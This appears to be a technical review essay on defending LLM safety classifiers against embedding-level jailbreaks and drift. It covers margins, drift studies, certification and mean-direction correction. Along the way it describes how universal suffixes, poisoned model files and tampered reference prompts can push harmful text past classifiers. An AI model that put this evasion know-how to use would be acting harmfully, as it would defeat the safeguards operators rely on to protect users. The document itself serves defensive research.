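# Correcting Embeddings at Detection Time to Protect Safety Classifiers from Embedding-Level Jailbreaks

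## Embeddings, safety classifiers and the ways an embedding can be disturbed

A safety classifier labels a prompt to a language model, or the model's response, as harmful or harmless. Companies run one alongside the main model to block dangerous requests before the model answers them, or dangerous answers before they reach the user. A jailbreak is an input designed to get harmful output past these protections. Many jailbreaks target the main model, while others target the classifier so that it passes text it should block.

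Neural networks compute with numbers, so a classifier first turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A vector that represents a piece of text is called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a fairly simple rule can separate most harmful texts from most harmless ones. An attacker can exploit this with an embedding-level perturbation, which is a change to the input or to the vectors themselves that moves the embeddings to where the rule gives the wrong answer. In a detection-time correction, the operator adjusts the embeddings while the classifier is running, before it produces a result, to try to undo that shift. This doesn't require retraining the main model, and in the simplest cases it takes only one subtraction and one division.

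### From a prompt to a verdict

A program called the tokeniser first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up one vector for each token in a table. This vector, the token embedding, does not yet depend on context, so "shoot" gets the same vector in a question about photography and in a threat.

The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into every token's vector, and a small network transforms the result. After several layers, the two uses of "shoot" have different vectors. Researchers call the intermediate vectors hidden states.

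The last layer outputs one vector per token, but most classifiers need one for the whole text. Combining the token vectors is called pooling, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods. Models that process text in both directions take the mean of all the token vectors, while models that process it from left to right take the last one, since only the last position draws on the whole text. Most systems then divide the pooled vector by its length to give it a length of 1. The result is the text embedding, which has 384 numbers in *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026).

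The final part is the classification head, which turns the text embedding into a score. A common simple head is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding x by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant b to get z = w·x + b. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps z to a score between 0 and 1, which the operator can treat as the probability that the text is harmful. The classifier blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen.

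A toy example with two numbers per vector shows how the classifier gets from token vectors to a decision. A harmful prompt has three tokens, whose final vectors are (2, 5), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Their mean is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the text embedding (0.6, 0.8). With weights (−2, 4) and b = −1, the head computes z = −1.2 + 3.2 − 1 = 1. This gives a score of 0.73, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier blocks the prompt.

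The sum of products w·x is a dot product. Dividing the dot product of two vectors by both their lengths gives their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Embeddings of length 1 all lie on the unit sphere (a circle, in the toy model), so their dot product equals their cosine similarity, and an embedding can move on the sphere only by changing direction.

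Suppose someone now appends a fourth token whose final vector is (7, 0) and, for simplicity, that the other three vectors stay the same. The mean becomes (4, 3) and the text embedding becomes (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine similarity with the old embedding is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. As a result, z falls to −0.2 and the score falls to 0.45, which is low enough for the prompt to get through. In a real transformer, the new token would also change the other three vectors through attention.

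Researchers compare classifiers by having them score many texts. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.90, 0.73 and 0.40, and three harmless ones score 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches two of the three harmful texts, a true positive rate (or recall) of 67%. It also blocks one of the three harmless texts, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would remove this false alarm and still catch the same two harmful texts. Lowering it to 0.35 would catch all three harmful texts but still block the harmless one.

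AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, so it does not depend on the choice of a single threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one. In the example, 8 of the 9 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.89. If the appended token lowers the second harmful score from 0.73 to 0.45, 7 pairs remain in order and the AUC drops to 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that harmful texts tend to score lower than harmless ones, which an attack can cause but a mere inability to tell the two apart cannot.

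Clean accuracy is how well a classifier does on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Studies measure it as the share of correct verdicts (4 of 6 in the example, at a threshold of 0.5), as AUC, or as F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are justified.

A classifier can have a good AUC and still flag too many harmless prompts. The logistic regression head that Ahmed and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.984, but at the default threshold of 0.25 it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe false alarms over "coke" the drink and "kill the lights". Because of such false alarms, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, compared recall at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. A classifier with linear heads caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict caught 10.1%,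 although the two had nearly equal F1. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank the texts too coarsely.

An attack can also lower scores without scrambling their order, in which case lowering the threshold would be enough. Ahmed and colleagues report something like this for 60 prompts that hide a harmful request inside an innocent framing. Their best classifier caught none at a threshold of 0.25 and all of them at 0.03, with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. However, the same paper reports scores of about 0.02 for most of those 60 prompts, which is below both thresholds, so the result at 0.03 may not be reliable.

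### A small head on an embedding, or a fine-tuned guard model

In one common design, the operator keeps an existing embedding model unchanged and trains only a small head on its output. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, tested three such heads: logistic regression, a small neural network with two hidden layers, and a support vector machine, which places the boundary between the two classes with the widest possible gap on either side. This design takes little compute. The embedding model in Reflex-Guard has 33 million parameters, and it took 35 of the roughly 38 milliseconds that a check with logistic regression required. The head takes almost no time, and a subtraction on 384 numbers would take even less.

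The other design is the guard model, a safety classifier that developers make by fine-tuning a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) established this design at Meta with *Llama Guard*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 10,500 labelled prompts and responses to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, to list the categories of harm. The input contains the safety policy as well as the conversation, so an operator can change the policy by rewriting it. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, and the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its answer serves as the score. The model computes that probability from dot products between its last hidden state and one output vector for each token in the vocabulary, so its final step, much like the small classifier's, applies a set of weights to a vector.

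Many systems fall between the two. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, fine-tuned an embedding model of about 67 million parameters and got results comparable to Llama Guard's on one benchmark. Na's classifier is a fine-tuned encoder of 395 million parameters with three linear heads on its pooled vector. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family with both kinds of output. One version writes its verdict, and a streaming version has one head for the prompt and another that scores each response token as it appears.

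HaloGuard 2.0 also has a linear head that scores every token of the response. It stops the response if a single token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70. Such a system has no pooled vector, so a correction for text embeddings would have nothing to act on. An equivalent correction for hidden states would have to run at every token.

How easily an operator can correct an embedding depends on the type of classifier. With a separate head, the text embedding passes from one program to another, and the operator can alter it on the way with a line of code. In a guard model, the vectors are deep inside a network whose later layers developers trained on unaltered vectors, so a change at one layer affects every layer after it. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) lists the moderation services of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon as a separate class, in which the service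 computes a risk score and compares it with a threshold behind an interface. Customers of these services have no access to the vectors and must leave any correction to the provider.

### Who or what moves the vectors

An attacker who can only type text moves the vectors indirectly. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, call this black-box access, where the attacker can send queries and read the text that comes back but cannot see the weights or other internals. Such an attacker cannot change a token embedding and can only choose which ones go in from a table, which has 32,100 rows in the embedding model Liang and colleagues mainly used. The number of possible texts is enormous, but most points on the unit sphere are not the embedding of any text.

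Liang and colleagues showed that certain suffixes, appended to almost any prompt, push its text embedding in the same direction and can bring a classifier's AUC to near chance. These suffixes exploit a mean direction that all of a model's text embeddings partly share. Typed attacks also displace the vectors of guard models. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, gave Llama Guard texts with appended suffixes, swapped words or rewritten sentences, and found that the vectors were already displaced at the embedding layer. The probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" stayed close to those for the original texts through layer 27 of 32, then diverged.

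Being limited to typing prompts into the target model doesn't necessarily limit what an attacker knows. They can prepare an attack with full access to one model and then type it into another. Luo and Han count such transferred prompts as black-box attacks.

An attacker who can edit the vectors isn't limited to those in the embedding table. In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added code to model files to shift the embeddings of dangerous words while the model runs, leaving the text and weights unchanged. The six models they tested gave harmful answers to 96% of harmful requests on average. All six were text generators, and the study used a version of Llama Guard only to judge their answers, so the 96% figure doesn't directly measure how a safety classifier would perform under this attack.

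The remaining disturbance, drift, involves no attacker. It occurs when an operator trains a head on the embeddings from one version of a model and the developers then release an update that embeds the same texts slightly differently. Sahoo and colleagues simulated drift by adding random noise, by shifting every embedding in one fixed direction and by rotating them all. They found that a frozen head can fall to chance level, though they note that real updates may behave differently. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines a related case, in which the guard models WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 are fine-tuned on 2,000 examples of ordinary instructions, as an operator might do to adapt a guard to a new field. This fine-tuning changes the whole guard, whereas in the simulations of Sahoo and colleagues the embeddings change and the head stays fixed.

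Any operator whose classifier processes text from outside can be attacked through that text. The attacker need not be the user because, as Lenin and colleagues point out, the main model's context may also include web pages and tool outputs that the user didn't write. Drift is a risk for operators who keep a separate classifier head, especially if another company hosts the embedding model and decides when to update it.

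Attackers who edit the embedding vectors directly are less common. Someone who runs the whole system on their own machine has no need to edit them, because they can switch the classifier off. The realistic risk is that an operator downloads and installs a guard or embedding model that someone has tampered with. In that case, checking the files' origin and the code that comes with them looks like a better defence than correcting the vectors, because hostile code could act after the correction as easily as before it.

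Results about one kind of disturbance often don't carry over to another, partly because the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose random noise changes each of the d numbers in an embedding independently, with standard deviation σ, and ignore the rescaling to length 1. The noise has a total length of about σ√d, but it typically shifts the head's total z by only about |w|σ, where |w| is the length of the weight vector w, because nearly all of the noise is at right angles to w. An attacker who could choose any change of the same length would point it directly opposite to w and shift z by |w|σ√d, which is about 30 times as much for an embedding of 896 numbers, one of the sizes in the study by Sahoo and colleagues. A head may therefore withstand random drift of a given size but fail against an attack of the same size. An attacker who can only type text falls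 somewhere in between, since the worst possible point may not be the embedding of any text.

A classifier that withstands every change to its vectors up to some distance also withstands any typed attack that moves those vectors no farther, but withstanding such typed attacks does not guarantee that it withstands every change within that distance.

How far an attacker can usefully move the vectors also depends on the target. Yuan and colleagues found that moving a generator's vectors too far made its answers go off topic, so harmful answers appeared only within a limited range of displacement. An attack on a classifier only has to produce the wrong label, so this upper limit disappears if the attacker can disturb the classifier's vectors without changing the generator's. The limit usually returns when the attack is typed text, because the same words have to mislead the classifier and still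 get a useful answer from the main model.

Drift is also easier to repair, at least in principle. It affects harmless and harmful texts alike and stays the same until the next update, so an operator with fresh labelled examples can refit the head. Sahoo and colleagues recommend doing so after every update. I expect refitting to help less against an attacker, who moves only selected texts and can change methods the following week, but these experiments don't test this.

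### Where a defence can act

Luo and Han sort jailbreak defences by six stages of the whole system: training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guard. In that scheme, a safety classifier is an input or output guard, and correcting its embeddings happens inside it. A defender can intervene at a sequence of points within the classifier itself.

| Place | Example of a defence | Detection-time correction? |
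|---|---|---|
| Text | Paraphrase or decode the prompt | No |
| Token embeddings | Add noise, or a learned repair, after the lookup | Yes |
| Hidden layers | Filter the hidden states between layers | Yes |
| Final vector | Subtract the average embedding and rescale to length 1 | Yes |
| Head and threshold | Refit the weights, lower the threshold | No |
| Weights of the embedding or guard model | Fine-tune on examples of attacks | No |

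An operation counts as correcting embeddings at detection time only if it takes embeddings as input and returns embeddings, and does so for each input while the classifier is running. Paraphrasing the prompt often changes the embeddings a great deal, but it fails the first condition because it operates on the words. Reflex-Guard's decoding step fails for the same reason, since it finds and decodes text in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, before the embedding model runs. Without that step, recall on encoded harmful prompts fell from 100% to 7%, but this is not evidence that a displaced vector can be repaired.

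Retraining only the head does not count as correcting embeddings at detection time, because it leaves the vectors unchanged and happens before the next input arrives. But some changes to the embeddings are equivalent to changing the head. If an operator subtracts a fixed vector m from every embedding before a linear head, the score becomes w·(x − m) + b = w·x + (b − w·m). This is the original classifier with a different constant, so its AUC cannot change. Rescaling each vector to length 1 after the subtraction removes this equivalence, because the divisor varies from text to text and no single change to the head's weights can reproduce it.

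A trained module that stays frozen in use counts as correction at detection time because it alters the vectors of every new input. Lv and colleagues insert such a module after the token embeddings of a guard model, having trained it on a few hundred ordinary and attacked texts. It replaces each vector x with x + γΔ(x), where Δ is a small network and γ is a learned number that sets the strength of the repair. The guard's original weights stay fixed. Their full system also adjusts the attention weights, which govern how the vectors mix, and that part fits the definition less well.

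Some corrections also involve retraining the classifier head. Subtracting and rescaling shifts the embeddings of harmless, untouched texts too, so a head trained on the old embeddings now receives inputs that differ from its training data. The operator can quickly retrain a small head on corrected embeddings, but a comparison of results with and without the correction then reflects both the correction and the retraining.

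## How far an embedding can move before a safety classifier fails

The farther an embedding can move before the classifier fails, the less a correction has to fix. For a linear head, a short calculation gives this distance exactly for each embedding.

### The distance to the boundary

A linear head computes z = w·x + b and, with a score threshold of 0.5, blocks a text when z is 0 or more. The embeddings with z = 0 form the boundary between blocking and allowing, which is a straight line in the toy model with two numbers per vector and a flat surface in higher dimensions.

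If something adds a vector δ to the embedding, the total becomes w·(x + δ) + b = z + w·δ. The dot product w·δ equals |w||δ|cos θ, where θ is the angle between the displacement and the weight vector. A displacement at right angles to w has cos θ = 0 and doesn't change the score, however long it is. A displacement directly opposite to w has cos θ = −1 and lowers z by |w| per unit of length, which is the fastest way down. The shortest displacement that brings a harmful text to the boundary therefore has the length

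|w·x + b| / |w|.

This is the embedding's distance from the boundary, or its margin. Any displacement shorter than the margin leaves the verdict unchanged, whatever its direction. The division by |w| matters when comparing classifiers, because a classifier with more confident scores is not necessarily harder to mislead. Multiplying w and b by 10 would make every z ten times as large and move the scores towards 0 and 1, but no embedding would be any farther from the boundary.

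In the toy example, the weights (−2, 4) have length √20 ≈ 4.47, and the harmful prompt at (0.6, 0.8) had z = 1, so its margin is 1/4.47 = 0.22. The shortest displacement to the boundary is (0.1, −0.2), which takes the embedding to (0.7, 0.6), where z = −1.4 + 2.4 − 1 = 0. That point lies slightly inside the unit circle. To reach the boundary while keeping its length of 1, the embedding has to turn by 13.6 degrees. The appended token turned it by 16 degrees, so the prompt got through.

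Lowering the threshold to 0.25 moves the boundary to z = ln(0.25/0.75) ≈ −1.1, so the same prompt now has a margin of 2.1/4.47 = 0.47. This increases the harmful prompt's margin by about 0.25 and reduces the margins of harmless texts on the other side by the same amount, so some of them become false alarms.

The formula also works for a guard model that chooses between the tokens "safe" and "unsafe". In that case, x is the last hidden state and w is the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. The formula doesn't give the margin of an input token embedding, because the layers between that embedding and the last hidden state are not linear.

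### Random and chosen displacements

Random noise is almost perpendicular to w, so only about 1/√d of a random displacement affects the score, or 0.033 for an embedding of 896 numbers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that a random displacement must be on the order of √d times the margin to change a linear classifier's verdict, and extended the result to boundaries with small enough curvature.

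If an embedding of 896 numbers has a margin of 0.1, an attacker who can choose any displacement needs one of length 0.1 to cross the boundary, a turn of about 6 degrees. A random displacement of the same length typically moves the embedding only 0.003 towards or away from the boundary. If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, a random displacement needs a length of about 1.3 for a 1% chance of crossing, and a length of 3, three times that of the embedding, for a chance of about one in six. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a similar calculation for a linear classifier with 2,500 dimensions, in which random noise had to be at least 15 times as long as a chosen displacement when the permitted chance of error was 1%.

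These estimates assume that the displacement has no systematic relation to w. The proof for Gaussian noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) makes a similar assumption, that the weight vector itself is random. Someone who types prompts can't choose the displacement freely but doesn't pick it at random either, and Fawzi and colleagues also analysed a case in between. If an attacker can combine m randomly oriented directions in any proportion, the shortest successful displacement is about √(d/m) times the margin. With 896 dimensions and nine such directions, that is 10 times the margin instead of 30. A suffix that happens to push embeddings roughly against w can succeed with a much shorter displacement than nine random directions would need.

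### A simulated drift experiment

The difference between random and chosen directions matters for interpreting a result by Sahoo and colleagues. They took 10,000 reader comments from the Civil Comments collection, half of which crowdworkers had rated toxic, and embedded them with two Qwen language models. They trained a logistic regression head on 7,000 comments, froze it, and tested it on 2,000 others whose embeddings they had displaced. The comments were ordinary text, and no attacker was involved.

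Before the embeddings were moved, the classifier head had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. Drift with a magnitude σ below 0.01 reduced the AUC by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028 the AUC was 0.4975, no better than guessing, and it was between 0.50 and 0.52 as σ rose to 0.10.

The head's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while its accuracy fell to 51.7%, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. When it was 90% confident, it was right 56% of the time. The head stays confident because noise in z flips the sign of some totals without pulling them towards 0, and a total far from 0 on the wrong side produces a confident mistake. An operator who watches only the average confidence could easily miss the failure.

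Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as about 1 degree of drift, or 2% of the embedding's length. This is true of only one of the drift types they tested. Their formulas use σ in three different ways, and the resulting turns differ greatly for an embedding of 896 numbers:

| Drift type | Change to each embedding before rescaling | Turn at σ = 0.02 | Turn at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Independent noise with standard deviation σ in every number | 31° | 77° |
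| Directional | The same vector of length σ for every text | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Rotation | The same matrix for every text, with an angle of σ × 90° | 1.8° | 13.5° |

The Gaussian figure follows from the length of the noise. Adding independent noise with σ = 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers produces a noise vector of length about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. This vector is nearly at right angles to the embedding, which has length 1, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.6) ≈ 31 degrees. At σ = 0.028, the turn is about 40 degrees.

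A collapse under that much noise is unsurprising, especially because the head standardises its inputs, subtracting each number's average over the training texts and dividing by its standard deviation. In a unit vector of 896 numbers, a typical number is about 1/√896 = 0.033 in size, and its standard deviation is on average no larger than that. Noise of 0.02, added to every number, is therefore at least 60% of a typical number's standard deviation. The more informative result is at σ = 0.01, where the embeddings turn by about 17 degrees but the head's performance fell only slightly. As the margin calculation predicts, the head tolerates a fairly large random displacement.

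Sahoo and colleagues explain the threshold differently. They assume a total of z = 1 and a weight vector of length √d, which gives a squared signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at σ = 0.02. They treat classification as guesswork when this ratio is below 3. But at 2.79 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, which would push a total of 1 below 0 only about 5% of the time. Their calculation leaves out the standardisation, which greatly increases the noise that reaches the score.

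The result for directional drift is harder to explain. Adding a fixed vector to every embedding, like subtracting one, leaves the AUC unchanged unless the rescaling afterwards reorders the scores. For a random fixed direction, the divisor used in that rescaling varies by less than a tenth of a percent at σ = 0.02 and by about half a percent at σ = 0.15. Such a drift could ruin the accuracy by pushing most texts to one side of the threshold, but it should barely affect the AUC. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report an AUC between 0.46 and 0.52 for all three types of drift at the largest magnitude.

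The published formulas don't account for that result. The code may have processed the displaced embeddings differently from the original ones in some other way. That would also fit the sudden drop at the first displaced checkpoint and the similar results for all three types, but this is a guess. Rotation is less puzzling, because it mixes variation from other directions into the score and can reorder the texts. Whether a few degrees are enough depends on the length of the head's weights.

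The experiment is therefore good evidence that independent noise turning each embedding by 30 to 40 degrees can defeat a frozen toxicity classifier without much reducing its confidence, but not that one degree of drift can. It also provides little evidence about deliberately chosen displacements, for which the margin is the relevant number.

In the study's comparison of the two Qwen models, the classifier on the instruction-tuned model lost 41.2% of its AUC at the largest drift, and the one on the base model lost 39.2%. Sahoo and colleagues attribute such differences to alignment training, but model size could equally be the cause, because the tuned model has 4 billion parameters and the base model has 0.6 billion.

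### What real updates do to a frozen head

Two later studies used actual model updates instead of the simulated drift. Both tested linear probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states. The inputs were again ordinary texts.

Duan (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by a median of 0.002 to 0.006. Fine-tuning lowered it by a median of 0.037 to 0.057, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. Probes for harmful prompts started with a median AUC of 0.946 and lost a median of 0.024 across all the updates. These losses fall far short of a collapse to 0.5, which is chance level. In a smaller check, retraining the probe on the updated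 hidden states recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so those states still held most of the information.

A classifier's error rates at the threshold an operator uses can change a lot even when its AUC falls only slightly. In Duan's tests, the probes for harmful prompts lost a median of 10 percentage points of recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, examined this problem in 18 comparisons covering 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Another Mistral update cut recall from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The false positive rate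 at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

This roughly matches the formulas for directional drift, which predict that the scores move together and keep their order. The real changes also stretch the scores somewhat. In 63 further tests, Shire and Kim estimated the change in the false positive rate from just the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores after the update. Their estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73% when they used a shift alone.

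Their measurements of fine-tuned models also show that a long enough displacement can have a large effect even when it is almost perpendicular to the probe's weights. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on a general instruction dataset and, separately, on a safety dataset. After the general fine-tuning, the average harmless prompt had moved by about 29 units, measured in standard deviations of the hidden state's 4,096 numbers, and the cosine between its movement and the weights was −0.0013. After the safety fine-tuning, it had moved by 51 units with a cosine of 0.041. Both shifts were within about 2.5 degrees of a right angle to the weights, but the movement along the weights was about 0.04 units in the first case and 2.1 in the second. The share of harmful prompts flagged rose by 4 and 27 percentage points respectively.

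Correcting embeddings at detection time has also been tested on real drift. Duan fitted a matrix that maps the updated hidden states back towards the old ones, using the same unlabelled prompts in both versions of the model, and applied it before the frozen probe. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC to at least 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two such maps and found that they preserved the AUC but often not the false positive rate. The rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one map, and in 13 of the 27 with the other, which allows only rotations and reflections.

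Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked better for this purpose. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested it, it brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, without new labels or changes to the embeddings. But when they replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

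### Testing a whole region at once

The margin guarantees the same verdict for every vector within a certain distance of one embedding. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) sought a guarantee for a whole region in which harmful texts lie. They fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B as safety classifiers and passed 10,000 exchanges labelled toxic through each. They drew boxes around the vectors that reached the classification head, and tested whether the classifier would score any point in a box as harmless.

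A box gives each coordinate x_i a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. Since z is a sum of separate terms w_i·x_i plus a constant, it is lowest at the corner of the box where x_i equals l_i for each positive weight and u_i for each negative weight. The score always increases with z, so this corner also has the lowest score. If it scores above the threshold, every point in the box does. The proof uses no approximation, and the test takes one pass through the coordinates.

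Suppose two harmful texts have the vectors (0.2, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.9), which need not have length 1 here. With the toy weights (−2, 4) and b = −1, both have z = 0.6 and a score of 0.65, so the classifier blocks them. The smallest upright box around the two vectors runs from 0.2 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. At its worst corner, (1.0, 0.5), z = −2 + 2 − 1 = −1 and the score is 0.27, so the box fails the test even though the classifier blocks both texts.

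Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the axes to follow the directions in which the data vary most. In the toy case, the rotated box shrinks to the line between the two texts, where every point scores 0.65. With thousands of texts, the rotated box still has empty corners. They also tried replacing the single box with several smaller ones around clusters of similar vectors.

All three classifiers failed with both the single box and the multiple boxes. The single box would have failed even without empty corners, because it contained toxic exchanges that the classifiers missed. Some of the 10,000 toxic exchanges used to build it scored as low as 0.070 with BERT, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama, far below the thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. Some of these misses may be debatable, since one of the two examples that Kezins and colleagues print pairs a bigoted prompt with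 a fairly innocuous response. In the other, the response repeats the prompt's ethnic stereotype.

The worst corner may not correspond to any text. A box contains a continuum of points, while texts form a discrete set, and the embedding function has no inverse that could turn any given point back into words. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap and note that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region belong to valid sentences. A corner is particularly unlikely to be one of them. If each coordinate followed a bell curve, the extremes among 10,000 texts would lie nearly four standard deviations from the average. The worst corner is at an extreme in every coordinate, so it would be nearly four times as far from the centre as a typical text.

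The boxes also leave out much of what they are meant to cover. When Kezins and colleagues built a single box for Llama from 9,900 toxic exchanges, it contained only 23 of 100 new ones. A new exchange is inside the box only if it falls within the observed range on every axis. With thousands of axes, a small chance of falling outside the range on each one adds up to a large chance of falling outside the box.

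For a less rigid test, Kezins and colleagues fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. If x follows such a distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ (which records how the coordinates vary together), then z follows a bell curve with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, and a standard calculation gives the share above the threshold. They did this for the threshold that best balanced recall against false alarms, and for a lower one that caught all 100 harmful texts in a test set. The false alarm rates below follow from the precision they report on 100 harmless texts.

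| Classifier | Recall, best threshold | Coverage, best threshold | Coverage, lower threshold | False alarms, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |

For Llama the two thresholds are the same. At the lower threshold, BERT reaches full coverage but flags more than half of the harmless texts. GPT-2 has the highest coverage at the best threshold but the lowest recall on real texts. A fitted distribution can place much of its mass where few texts lie, and for Llama the method ignored correlations between coordinates. The coverage percentages are therefore better read as properties of the fitted model than as the chance of catching a harmful prompt.

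Both tests cover only the classification head. They don't bound how far a typed attack can move the vector before it reaches the head, and Lv and colleagues found that in Llama Guard the displacement begins at the embedding layer. Certificates from random noise instead cover a ball around each individual input.

A smaller region is easier to certify but contains fewer unseen texts. Casadio and colleagues measured this trade-off and found that regions built from altered versions of a sentence, such as paraphrases and misspellings, worked better than fixed-size balls or cubes around it. Training the classifier against the worst points in those regions allowed more of them to be certified. Even then, an embedding model can place a sentence with a different meaning inside the region. In their example, a region around a question about whether the user is talking to a human also contains a language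 model's supposed paraphrase, which asks whether someone enjoys conversation. A classifier certified on that region would be guaranteed to misclassify the second question.

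## Removing the direction that all text embeddings share

To undo a displacement, an operator has to separate it from the part of the embedding that carries the text's meaning. This is easiest when the displacement runs along a direction that holds little information about any text. Most text embedding models have such a direction, and the operator can remove it from every embedding without first identifying the ones an attacker has moved.

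### The shared mean

The average embedding of many unrelated texts is often far from zero, whereas it would be close to zero if embeddings pointed evenly in all directions. Ren, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 English Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 models. The average, written μ, had a length between 0.19 and 0.86 depending on the model, while a single embedding has length 1.

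Dividing μ by its length gives the mean direction, μ̂. Every embedding is a multiple of μ̂ plus a remainder at right angles to it. When μ is long, the multiple is similar for all texts, so texts differ mostly in the remainder.

The embeddings have unit length, so cosine similarity is a dot product, and its average over all pairs of texts is |μ|², the squared length of the mean embedding. Liang and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.71 between ordinary texts for the embedding model sentence-t5-base, which implies that μ has length √0.71 ≈ 0.84. Ren and colleagues measured this length directly and also got 0.84.

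Researchers noticed the shared mean well before anyone used it in an attack. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied older models that give each word one fixed vector, and found a common mean between a sixth and a half as long as the average word vector. After they subtracted it, a few directions still accounted for much of the variation, and the top two largely reflected word frequency. Removing both the mean and these directions, about one direction per hundred dimensions, improved text classification on ordinary inputs in 34 of 40 combinations of word vectors, dataset and network.

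### The formulas

Let x be an embedding, and let the operator compute μ once from a reference set of texts. Subtract-and-rescale (R1) takes away the average and scales the result back to length 1:

x′ = (x − μ) / |x − μ|

Project-and-rescale (R2) removes the embedding's whole component along the mean direction before rescaling:

p = x − (x·μ̂)μ̂, then x′ = p / |p|

R1 subtracts the same vector from every text embedding, so an embedding that lies farther than average along the mean direction keeps the excess. R2 removes each embedding's entire component in that direction.

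Standardisation treats each number in the embedding separately, using that number's average μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over the reference texts:

x′ᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

All-but-the-Top subtracts the mean and then removes the D directions u₁ to u_D in which the centred vectors vary most. These directions are called principal components. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the procedure to vectors from newer models, in which a word's vector depends on its context:

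x′ = (x − μ) − Σ (u_k·x)u_k

Whitening uses all the principal components instead of removing a few. The columns of the matrix U are these components, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each:

x′ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

The formula expresses the centred embedding in terms of the components and divides each coordinate by the standard deviation along that component. The resulting embeddings vary equally in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) proposed this as an easy way to improve sentence embeddings, and *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu, 2024) reproduced the improvement for BERT on sentence-similarity tasks.

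For classification, by contrast, average accuracy over seven datasets fell for all eight models they tested, by 2.5 points for the least affected model and 15.2 points for LLaMA. The three models with the longest embeddings (4,096 numbers) lost the most.

A linear head could undo whitening exactly with different weights, so these losses probably arise in training. Whitening enlarges the lowest-variance directions the most, and a head trained on a few thousand texts can easily learn accidental patterns in them.

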